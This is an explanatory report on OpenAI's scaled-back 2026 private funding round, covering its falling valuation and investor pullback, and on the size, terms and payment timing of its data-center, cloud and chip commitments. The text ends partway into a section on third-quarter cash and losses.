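# OpenAI's Reduced October 2026 Funding Round and Its Computing Plans

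## What OpenAI set out to raise and what it got

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence models and sells access to them, most visibly through the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now runs its business through a for-profit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose shares are not publicly traded. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers, and it expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). It spends much more than it earns, and much of that spending goes to compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run its models. Investors have helped cover the difference, most recently in a March 2026 round of $122 billion, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026)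 describes as by far the company's largest.

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion. By early December it had about $11 billion in hand and was still looking for buyers, after lowering its target to about $20 billion and its asking price by roughly a tenth. The $20 billion in many headlines is the amount OpenAI hopes to raise, not the amount it has received.

### How a private funding round works

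A company with no listed shares has no daily market price. When it wants money from investors it creates new shares and sells them to a fairly small group of funds, companies and wealthy people, and the two sides have to agree on what the whole business is worth before they can say what one share costs. That agreed worth, before the new money arrives, is the pre-money valuation. Add the new money and the result is the post-money valuation. The new investors' share of the company follows directly:

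stake sold = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

If a company raises $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $90 million, its post-money valuation is $100 million and the new investors own 10%. If the $90 million were instead the post-money valuation, the company would have been worth $80 million before the round, and the same $10 million would have bought 11.1%. The distinction matters a lot for a small company but much less for OpenAI, because the new money is tiny relative to its valuation.

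Normally, investors submit terms, and one of them, the lead, negotiates the valuation with the company. Other investors then accept the lead's price and ask for an allocation, the share of the round each may buy. An investor can reduce its allocation or withdraw until it signs. At the first close, the first group of investors signs and pays. The company can then hold later closes for other investors, usually at the same price, until it reaches its target or gives up on it.

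### From the September pitch to the December extension

OpenAI and investors disagreed about the company's valuation before the size of the round was settled. In mid-September investors were offering to buy in at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). Investors seem to have initiated the round. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over*, writes that funds from the United Arab Emirates proposed it that month. By the end of September OpenAI was pitching a $30 billion round at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

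*OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 5 October, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, that OpenAI had chosen no lead investor and was presenting $1.4 trillion, before the new money, as a fixed price, which is an unusual way to price a funding round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that already owned a stake in OpenAI, was discussing a syndicate of Emirati funds worth as much as $10 billion. The asset manager BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and two existing shareholders, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, were also in talks.

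The fixed price lasted about three weeks. On 22 October, CNBC and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was now seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while still raising up to $30 billion, and that the Emirati investors would lead the round with the American investment firm Coatue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, summarizes Financial Times reporting that some investors had pushed back on the higher valuation. OpenAI asked for signatures by the end of the following week. It described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It has since planned the IPO for 2027.

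On the deadline, Friday 30 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original target. The Emirati funds were still likely to be the largest backers, in a deal that would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz planned to invest, and wealthy individuals would be able to buy in later at the same valuation. BlackRock, Thrive and the University of California are not on that list, which may mean that they dropped out or only that reporters were not told about them.

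Investors wired $11 billion in the first close on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Two investors confirmed to Reuters that MGX and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, took part (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). The amount each backer contributed is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether MGX's syndicate supplied anything close to the $10 billion it had discussed. The same two investors recalled an opening valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is consistent with the mid-September accounts. The $1.25 trillion valuation is $250 billion below that figure and $150 billion below the one OpenAI formally pitched.

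Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, then said that the round remained open. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) reports that she also described the valuation as almost one and a half times that of the March round. That is correct, since $1.25 trillion is 1.47 times the March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI lowered its asking price, but shareholders who bought in March still have a large gain on paper.

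OpenAI may have held a second close, but the reported total of $15 billion is unconfirmed. On 12 November a market-news account on X posted that figure, crediting CNBC, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated the post. On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the round, still put the sum secured at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had extended the window for commitments. The Financial Times figure deserves more trust because it is later and better sourced.

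Press accounts put the amount secured at about $11 billion by 2 November, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the investment-news site HedgeCo.Net. The reported figure was the same on 6 November, when the cash arrived, and on 1 December, so the extra month appears to have brought in little or nothing.

### Is $1.25 trillion before or after the new money?

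Reports differ on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. CNBC's account of 22 October excluded it, and two separate summaries of that account, by Dina and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, agree. The headline of 凤凰网's report, *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), uses the Chinese term for "pre-money valuation". The HedgeCo.Net article, however, attributes a post-money figure to the Financial Times's report of 30 October.

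The $1.25 trillion valuation is probably pre-money. The $1.4 trillion pitch was a pre-money figure, and Bloomberg described the cut as $150 billion, a comparison that makes sense only if both figures are pre-money. The investors who paid on 6 November also needed a definite share price, at a time when nobody knew whether the round would end at $11 billion or $20 billion. A pre-money valuation sets that price whatever the final total, while a post-money valuation does so only if everyone assumes a total in advance. OpenAI could have assumed the full $20 billion and worked back to a pre-money valuation of $1.23 trillion, so the answer will remain uncertain until it publishes the terms. The difference is at most $20 billion, or 1.6% of the valuation, which is well within the rounding of the figures.

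### Why investors held back

The most obvious explanation is the stock market. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed at a record on 6 October and was 7.8% lower by 30 October. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% on 29 October after it published its results, and the index fell 2.9% the next day, the day of OpenAI's deadline. Investors had begun to question whether the biggest cloud companies would earn enough on their data centers and chips, and several large technology companies reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts expected. A fund that has just lost money on listed AI shares has less to invest in an unlisted company, and it can now buy the listed shares for less. According to the Financial Times, some of OpenAI's investors cut their commitments as AI stocks sold off.

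This explains the smaller target better than it explains the lower price. OpenAI had already cut its price by 11% by 22 October, a week before the worst days. Dina's figures imply that the Nasdaq was only about 5% below its record on the evening before the deadline. One bad week in October also doesn't explain why the total had not moved by December.

In early October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had finished the third quarter with about $50 billion of net annualized revenue, some $20 billion less than earlier signals had suggested. Annualized revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so a company can report a high figure without ever having earned that much in a year. On 8 October SiliconANGLE tied a slide in AI stocks to the Financial Times report. Some of October's market fall therefore seems to have begun with OpenAI itself, and it would be a mistake to count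 the revenue news and the market fall as independent causes.

The report would have bothered a buyer because lower revenue made the price higher relative to revenue. If annualized revenue had been $70 billion, a price of $1.4 trillion would have been 20 times revenue, but with $50 billion it was 28 times. The reduced price of $1.25 trillion is still 25 times revenue, and OpenAI would have had to ask $1 trillion to return to 20. An investor who had been content with the September terms, given what was then understood about revenue, therefore faced a worse deal after the price cut than the one they had seemed to have before the news.

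It is unclear what accounts for the missing $20 billion. The word "net" suggests one possible explanation, though this is a guess. A company can report its revenue before or after subtracting what it owes to partners who resell its products or take a share of sales, and the two figures can differ greatly. If that explains the gap, only what outsiders knew about the business changed in October, though the buyer's calculation gives the same result either way.

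The growth figures are also less clear than investors should expect. Deutscher gives the $50 billion as a 77% increase on the year before. OpenAI told the Financial Times, in Faisal's paraphrase, that annualized revenue "grew more than 70 percent in the third quarter", which most readers would take as growth over three months. On that reading, both figures can be true only if annualized revenue was no higher in June 2026 than in September 2025, at about $28 billion. Steady growth of 77% a year to the same $50 billion would have produced about $44 billion of revenue in calendar 2026, but OpenAI expects $35 billion. A slow first half and a steep third quarter therefore look more plausible, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company had slowed in the first half before picking up after a June model launch.

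Kitson (2026) summarizes the Financial Times's December report in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The article mentions critics who questioned the company's ambiguous annualized figures and the reliability of its non-binding spending commitments. Some backers were irritated that OpenAI had presented the fall in its valuation as a benefit to them. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest in the round and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved.

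These complaints come from a handful of unnamed people, and anyone who may still buy has an interest in talking the price down. OpenAI replied that its annualized enterprise revenue had doubled and that it expected total revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. But the complaints match what investors did. In September, before the revenue report and the fall in shares, they offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, and they objected to $1.4 trillion while the round was still supposed to reach $30 billion. Investors doubted the price from the start, and the October news gave them more reason to.

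The remaining possible explanation is competition for the same money. OpenAI wanted to finish before its rival Anthropic listed its shares, because the two companies draw on similar investors, according to Reuters reporting that Dina cites. MGX, for example, holds stakes in both. OpenAI did not finish in time, and Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November. That sale could easily have absorbed money that might otherwise have filled the last $9 billion of OpenAI's round, though nobody has identified an investor who says so. The effect on price is clearer. OpenAI became more expensive during the round relative to Anthropic, the company investors most often compare it with. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, a quarter below early expectations of $2 trillion, while OpenAI had lowered its own valuation by about a tenth.

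None of these explanations accounts for the whole retreat. The price cut of 22 October seems to have resulted from an ambitious opening price and disappointing revenue news. Falling share prices were probably the main reason the target shrank a week later. The price and the Anthropic listing are more likely explanations for the stall in November.

### Price and demand

Every version of the round offered new investors only a small share of OpenAI. The table shows that share with the valuation read as pre-money and as post-money. The September pitch has only one entry because the reports agree that its valuation was pre-money.

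| Version of the round | Stake sold, if pre-money | Stake sold, if post-money |
|---|---|---|
| September pitch: $30 billion at $1.4 trillion | 2.1% | – |
| 22 October: $30 billion at $1.25 trillion | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 30 October target: $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| First close, 6 November: $11 billion at $1.25 trillion | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If OpenAI had sold the full $30 billion at the lower price, its existing owners would have given up about 2.4% of the company instead of the 2.1% they had expected. The difference was trivial, and the owners had good reason to accept it if investors would put up the money. A lower price should also have attracted more buyers, but the target fell by a third eight days after the price cut became public. OpenAI was offering a smaller stake than planned, at a lower price, and still had trouble selling it.

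Demand may have fallen between September and late October, leaving investors wanting less at any price. The reduced commitments support this explanation. Alternatively, investors may never have been willing to put in $30 billion at anything close to a $1.4 trillion valuation, and the September figure was only what OpenAI hoped for. The investors' own offer of $1.2 trillion supports this second explanation. Both are probably partly true, but an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed without the order book (the list of who offered how much at what price). In either case, a discount of 11% was too small to fill the round.

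Nobody can know whether a bigger discount would have raised the money OpenAI sought, but it would have reduced existing owners' stakes only modestly. At a pre-money valuation of $1 trillion, which would have restored the original multiple of revenue, $30 billion would have bought 2.9% of the company, less than one percentage point more than under the September terms. Dilution is therefore a poor explanation for OpenAI's reluctance to lower the valuation further.

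The valuation's other uses probably explain more. It sets expectations for the stock market listing and determines the value every earlier investor can report for its holding. It has also been hard to change since 6 November, because investors in the first close have paid on the basis of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI now sold the same shares to later investors for less, it would have to compensate the first-close investors or anger them. With the price more or less fixed, any further weakness in demand has to reduce the amount raised.

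An investor who is still undecided also has a reason to wait. Shares bought in the private round are hard to sell until OpenAI lists, which it now plans to do in the first half of 2027. If the two investors who spoke to the Financial Times are right and the listing values OpenAI below $1.25 trillion, a buyer who waits a few months will pay less and get shares that can be sold on any trading day. OpenAI can counter this by persuading investors that the listing will go well. Extending the deadline gives them more reason to wait, because each extension leaves less time until the listing.

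## What OpenAI has agreed to buy: data centers, cloud capacity and chips

OpenAI collected about $11 billion from investors in November. By one count, it has signed compute contracts worth about $730 billion. Headline figures for its "commitments" over the past year or so have ranged from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, mostly because they include different things. The effect of a smaller funding round on OpenAI's plans depends on how much of this the company owes, to whom and when.

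OpenAI rents most of its compute. A cloud company such as Oracle or Microsoft builds or leases a data center, fills it with chips and charges OpenAI to use it, so the cloud company usually spends first and OpenAI pays over several years. The industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and in 2025 OpenAI's executives estimated that each gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $50 billion.

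Long contracts are attractive because short ones are so expensive. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an article in a newsletter that works from company filings, reports that a buyer who signs for three to six months pays about $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million under the five-year contracts on file. A company that needs gigawatts can hardly afford the short-term rate, but under a long contract it has to keep paying even if its revenue disappoints.

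### Contracts, options, letters of intent and targets

According to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, a maker of unusually large AI chips. The agreement also gives OpenAI the option to expand to 2 gigawatts by 2030, so calling it a "2-gigawatt deal" would overstate OpenAI's commitment by 1,250 megawatts.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. A letter of intent outlines a deal whose contract the companies still have to negotiate. A few clauses, such as those on confidentiality, may be binding, but the letter normally doesn't oblige either company to buy anything.

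A spending target is even less like a debt. It is the amount a company plans to spend, including on deals it has not yet negotiated, and management can change it at any time.

If money is short, OpenAI can lower a target, let an option lapse or leave a letter of intent unsigned without owing anything. Once it has signed a contract, it must pay, renegotiate or default. How strictly a contract binds OpenAI depends on its terms. Under a take-or-pay clause, the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Many contracts also let the buyer leave if the supplier delivers late, and some allow cancellation for a fee. These terms are not public for most of OpenAI's contracts.

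### The $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and $856 billion totals

In October 2025 the Financial Times put OpenAI's deals at roughly $1 trillion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* explains the total as more than 20 gigawatts of agreements with Nvidia, Oracle, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, at $50 billion per gigawatt. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, objected that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". He had a point about OpenAI's cash, since the company could lose about $10 billion that year. But the total overstated what OpenAI owed, because it counted Nvidia's letter of intent as a contract and included the full cost of data centers that other companies were going to own.

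The sum also counted some chips twice. Oracle fills data centers for OpenAI with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI pays for those chips through its Oracle bill, so the gigawatts in the Nvidia letter probably overlap with those in the Oracle contract.

A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He had recently said it covered a little over 30 gigawatts, which works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the $50 billion estimate, which suggests that Altman, too, was describing the cost of the whole build-out, whoever paid for it.

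The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz added up OpenAI's deals by supplier and estimated a total of $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. He estimated the yearly figures from announced terms and deployment schedules. About $610 billion of his total is for the cloud contracts known in late 2025, which were with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. The remaining $540 billion or so is for chip agreements, for which OpenAI had published no purchase prices.

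In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a smaller compute target of around $600 billion by 2030, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn*. A presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal, obtained by the Financial Times, showed about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure between 2026 and the end of 2030. Stan calculates a rise of roughly 43% in five months but warns that part of it may come from a difference in definition, because the word "infrastructure" appears only with the July figure.

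The totals also cover different periods, so they are easier to compare per year. The table assumes the February target covers the five years starting in 2026.

| Date | Total | Period | Average per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion | Approximate cost of all planned capacity, including partners' spending |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion | Target for spending on compute |
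| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion | Forecast for compute and infrastructure |

Much of the drop from $1.4 trillion to the February target came from the shorter period, though commentators took it as a retreat. By July the yearly average had nearly returned to its 2025 level. It is less clear whether OpenAI's own bill has, too. According to Stan, projected spending could rise while projected cash burn fell because partners finance much of the construction. If the $856 billion includes some of that construction, OpenAI would pay for that part gradually through rent, partly after 2030.

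None of the three totals is a sum of signed contracts. OpenAI came closest to giving one in April 2026, when it announced that it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, a goal it had originally set for 2029. That is about a third of the capacity behind Altman's $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) also reports that Stargate, which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank presented in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture, has become a catch-all brand for OpenAI's data-center plans.

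### What the $730.4 billion count includes

The $730.4 billion figure comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on the site's running ledger of signed compute contracts. AIStockWire counts each contract at face value, or at its maximum if the contract sets only a maximum. Two months earlier, in the newsletter article *AI* (2026), Parekh put OpenAI's compute deals at $750 billion. The two counts probably rest on the same announcements, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

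AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total includes $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft and $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras together. The remaining $138 billion equals the sum of the $38 billion contract that Amazon and OpenAI announced in November 2025 and the $100 billion expansion they announced in February 2026. The total therefore appears to cover contracts with only these five suppliers and to include nothing for chips from Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. AIStockWire published it two days before OpenAI's latest cloud contract, with TensorWave.

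The evidence behind the five is uneven. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so AIStockWire relies on suppliers' filings and company announcements.

Oracle's $300 billion, 41% of the total, is the least documented amount and comes from press reports. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and both companies' public statements and did not find the figure. Oracle disclosed in June 2025 that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 fiscal year, but did not name the customer.

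OpenAI is probably the customer in Oracle's unnamed contract. Oracle's backlog, or "remaining performance obligations", is the revenue it still expects from contracts that customers have already signed. Oracle reported a backlog of $638 billion for May 2026, 363% more than a year before, so the backlog in May 2025 was about $138 billion. By the end of August 2025 it had reached $455 billion. Oracle therefore added about $317 billion in the quarter in which it disclosed the unnamed contract. That increase is large enough to include a $300 billion contract, and few customers other than OpenAI seem likely to have signed one that size. Cape Fear Advisors also considers the attribution reasonable but stresses that it is an estimate.

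The Microsoft figure has better support. Microsoft and OpenAI announced the $250 billion contract in October 2025, and in January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. That is about $281 billion, enough to include the new contract and some older business. Amazon and OpenAI also announced their two sums jointly. Cerebras disclosed its contract in the filing for its share listing, and Tunguz's breakdown for CoreWeave adds up to $22.4 billion.

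AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of the $730.4 billion, so the documents don't show whether OpenAI could get out of those commitments. Anthropic's filings say its agreements with Amazon and Microsoft require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI may have accepted similar terms from the same suppliers, or it may have had the bargaining power to refuse them.

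### The main agreements

| Supplier | Size | Period | What triggers payment | Known exit terms | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion; 4.5 gigawatts | About five years from 2027 | Delivery of capacity | Undisclosed | Abilene campus nearly complete; next campus has its permits |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Undisclosed | Use of cloud services; any minimum undisclosed | Undisclosed | Signed |
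| Amazon | $38 billion plus $100 billion | Seven and eight years | Use of cloud services; any minimum undisclosed | Undisclosed | Capacity under the original contract due by the end of 2026 |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | Take-or-pay once capacity is available | Partly cancelable | Signed, in three parts |
| TensorWave | 457 megawatts; price undisclosed | Six years | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | First capacity due in the first half of 2027 |
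| Cerebras | Over $20 billion; 750 megawatts, with an option to reach 2 gigawatts | Through 2028; option to 2030 | Delivery in stages | Partly cancelable | Early deliveries |
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts | From the second half of 2026 | None under the letter of intent | No purchase obligation to exit | Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares instead |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | From the second half of 2026 | Chip purchases by OpenAI or its cloud suppliers | Undisclosed | TensorWave named as a provider |
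| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 to end of 2029 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Broadcom seeking finance for the chips |

**Oracle.** The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's contract with Oracle was worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. The two companies had announced the 4.5 gigawatts that July without giving a price. Oracle earns the money by delivering capacity, much of which it still has to build. In a statement of 20 November 2026, Oracle described its campus at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model, as nearly complete. Oracle said it had all its permits for the next gigawatt-scale campus, Shackelford, and expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there within weeks. Oracle issued the statement to rebut doubts about its funding, but outsiders can check its claims about the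 permits and racks.

**Microsoft.** OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as part of the October 2025 restructuring that created its present for-profit corporation. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute purchases, which freed OpenAI to sign with anyone. Neither company has published how many years the Azure commitment covers. OpenAI would spend an average of $50 billion a year over five years but $25 billion a year over ten, so the effect on its cash in 2027 is harder to estimate for this contract than for any of its other large ones.

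**Amazon.** The original $38 billion contract runs for seven years and gives OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. According to Tunguz's summary of the announcement, all the planned capacity will come online by the end of 2026, with room to expand in 2027 and beyond. The $100 billion expansion runs for eight years and includes about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Together, the two contracts cost OpenAI an average of about $18 billion a year.

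**CoreWeave and TensorWave** are "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave grew during 2025 from $11.9 billion to $15.9 billion and then $22.4 billion. CoreWeave describes its long-term contracts as take-or-pay, though AIStockWire classes the OpenAI agreement as partly cancelable.

TensorWave is a smaller Las Vegas company that uses only AMD chips. On 16 November, ten days after the first close of OpenAI's funding round, it announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, at several American sites reserved for OpenAI. It plans to finish the deployment by early 2028, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026). The companies did not disclose a price. At the rates Cape Fear Advisors found in other companies' five-year contracts, 457 megawatts would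 cost between $4.4 billion and $8.5 billion a year, or $27 billion to $51 billion over the full term. This estimate is rough because AMD's chips may rent for less than Nvidia's and filings do not all measure megawatts the same way. Even the low end of the range would make TensorWave a bigger supplier to OpenAI than CoreWeave.

**Nvidia.** Under a September 2025 letter of intent, OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt came into use. Instead, Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to buy $30 billion of shares in the round that closed in March. OpenAI still uses Nvidia chips on an enormous scale, mostly by renting them from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. A total of what OpenAI owes should exclude the 10 gigawatts, because the rental contracts already cover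 what it has actually ordered.

**AMD.** In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several product generations, beginning with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing. They take effect in stages as the deployment grows and AMD's share price rises, so OpenAI has a financial reason to complete the deployment as well as a need for the computing capacity. OpenAI does not have to buy the chips directly. The 457-megawatt TensorWave contract falls under the AMD partnership and would fill about 8% of it, so a total that included both agreements would count that capacity twice. TensorWave is the first neocloud that OpenAI and AMD have publicly named as a provider.

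**Broadcom.** OpenAI designs its own AI chips with Broadcom, an American chip company. In October 2025 the partners announced 10 gigawatts of these chips, with deployment to begin in the second half of 2026 (Fierce Network, *Encyclopedia of AI deals*) and finish by the end of 2029. At the time they had signed a term sheet, which is much closer to a letter of intent than to a purchase contract. A year later Broadcom was looking for more than $50 billion of financing for the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mark (2026), *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*. Lenders would presumably want to see firm orders before providing that much, so OpenAI may by now have committed to more than the term sheet, though any such terms are not public.

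**Cerebras.** In January 2026, people familiar with OpenAI's deal with Cerebras valued it at more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts, supplied in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Three months later, Cerebras's own filing valued the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion. Either the parties had changed the terms or the first figure was far too low. The discrepancy is a good reason to be careful with the other sums from unnamed sources, including Oracle's. The filing also disclosed a $1 billion loan from OpenAI to Cerebras (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cerebras can repay it by supplying capacity, so in effect OpenAI has paid for some of its compute in advance.

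A contract's value can be far larger than the deliveries made so far. Cerebras's cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million from all customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Even if all of that revenue had come from OpenAI, it would be only 0.7% of the contract's $20 billion value.

**Leases.** AIStockWire lists leases of data-center buildings in a separate table because tenants often resell the space as cloud capacity, and the same money could appear twice. This is sensible, but it may also leave out rent that OpenAI owes directly. SB Energy, a developer controlled by SoftBank, is building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas and reports a backlog of about $439 billion. AIStockWire's lease table totals only $201 billion for all tenants, so it cannot include most of that backlog.

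SB Energy's figure, however, is a poor measure of OpenAI's debt. In its registration statement, the company calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up*, an earlier article on the suppliers' filings, that SB Energy expects to record only about $1 billion of it as revenue within 24 months. Very little of whatever OpenAI eventually owes SB Energy falls due before the end of 2028.

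### How $300 billion becomes a yearly bill

The Oracle contract is the largest on the list and gives the best evidence of when the payments fall due. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its annual revenue, though it need not name the customer. Oracle had no such customer in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, when its revenue was $67.4 billion. Its revenue from OpenAI that year was therefore less than $6.7 billion, a small fraction of the contract's $300 billion.

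Oracle's schedule for its whole backlog shows a similar gradual increase. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* quotes the schedule Oracle filed for August 2025, shortly after signing the big contract. Oracle expected to earn 10% of the $455 billion backlog within a year, 25% over the following two years and 34% over the two after that. That is about $46 billion in the first year, then $57 billion a year, then $77 billion a year, with almost a third of the total still to come after August 2030. By August 2026 the backlog had grown to $664 billion, of which Oracle expected to earn about 13%, or $86 billion, in the next twelve months. These figures cover all of Oracle's customers, but they rise as one would expect if data centers open one after another.

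Three figures from separate sources on OpenAI's contract with Oracle fit together reasonably well in a simple example. Suppose Oracle delivers the 4.5 gigawatts in two equal blocks, one in June 2027 (the start of its 2028 fiscal year) and the other a year later, and OpenAI rents each for five years at a constant price. If the whole contract is worth $300 billion, each block costs $150 billion, or $30 billion a year. The first year's bill then matches the $30 billion contract that Oracle disclosed in 2025. The price is $13.3 million per megawatt per year, near the middle of the range that Cape Fear Advisors found for five-year contracts. The real delivery schedule is private and surely less regular.

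| Twelve months from June | Both blocks on time | Second block a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 2028 | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| 2029 | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| 2030 | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| 2031 | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| 2032 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 2033 | – | $30 billion |
| Total | $300 billion | $300 billion |

The first-year bill would be more than four times the most that OpenAI could have paid Oracle in the year to May 2026. It would double a year later to $60 billion, well above OpenAI's entire expected revenue for 2026. The increase begins just after the share listing that OpenAI plans for the first half of 2027, so the money from the November round has to last until the listing but does not have to pay for the contract at full size.

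The last column shows the effect of a construction delay. OpenAI would pay $30 billion less in the second year and pay that amount in 2033 instead. This would temporarily leave it with more cash, but it would still owe the same total unless the delay allowed it to cancel, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether it would. OpenAI would also go without 2.25 gigawatts for that year. Delays of this size are quite possible. In the three months to August 2026, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to all its customers, almost triple the amount in the previous quarter (Oracle, 2026). At that rate, a 2.25-gigawatt block for OpenAI would take Oracle's entire output for eight months.

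Prepayment could make OpenAI's payments fall earlier than the table above shows. Most of the growth in Oracle's backlog between December 2025 and May 2026 came from large AI contracts in which customers paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. Oracle took in $4.6 billion of long-dated prepayments in its 2026 fiscal year and another $11.4 billion in the next three months. It has not named the customers. OpenAI's 2025 contract predates most of these deals and may work the traditional way, with payment on delivery. But if OpenAI has agreed to prepay for later capacity, it will pay before the data center opens.

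On the example's schedule with no delay, OpenAI would pay Oracle about $185 billion by the end of 2030 and the other $115 billion afterward. Even if everything else in AIStockWire's count fell due by 2030, the contracts it counts, including Oracle's, would account for only about $615 billion of the $856 billion forecast in July for 2026 to 2030. The remaining $240 billion or so would have to come from TensorWave, chips, leases, OpenAI's own construction, and deals it has yet to sign. OpenAI can cut the unsigned deals without any supplier's permission, but their total value is not public.

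## How a $10 billion shortfall compares with OpenAI's cash needs

OpenAI expects to spend about $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it takes in, so the $10 billion it cut from its funding target would have lasted less than three months at this year's rate. It had more than $100 billion in the bank at the end of September, so it can pay this winter's bills without that $10 billion. But under its projections through 2030, OpenAI would have to raise several times the amount that investors balked at this autumn.

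### Losses and cash in the third quarter

OpenAI's revenue reached a record $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue had been $6.7 billion in the second quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and enterprise products.

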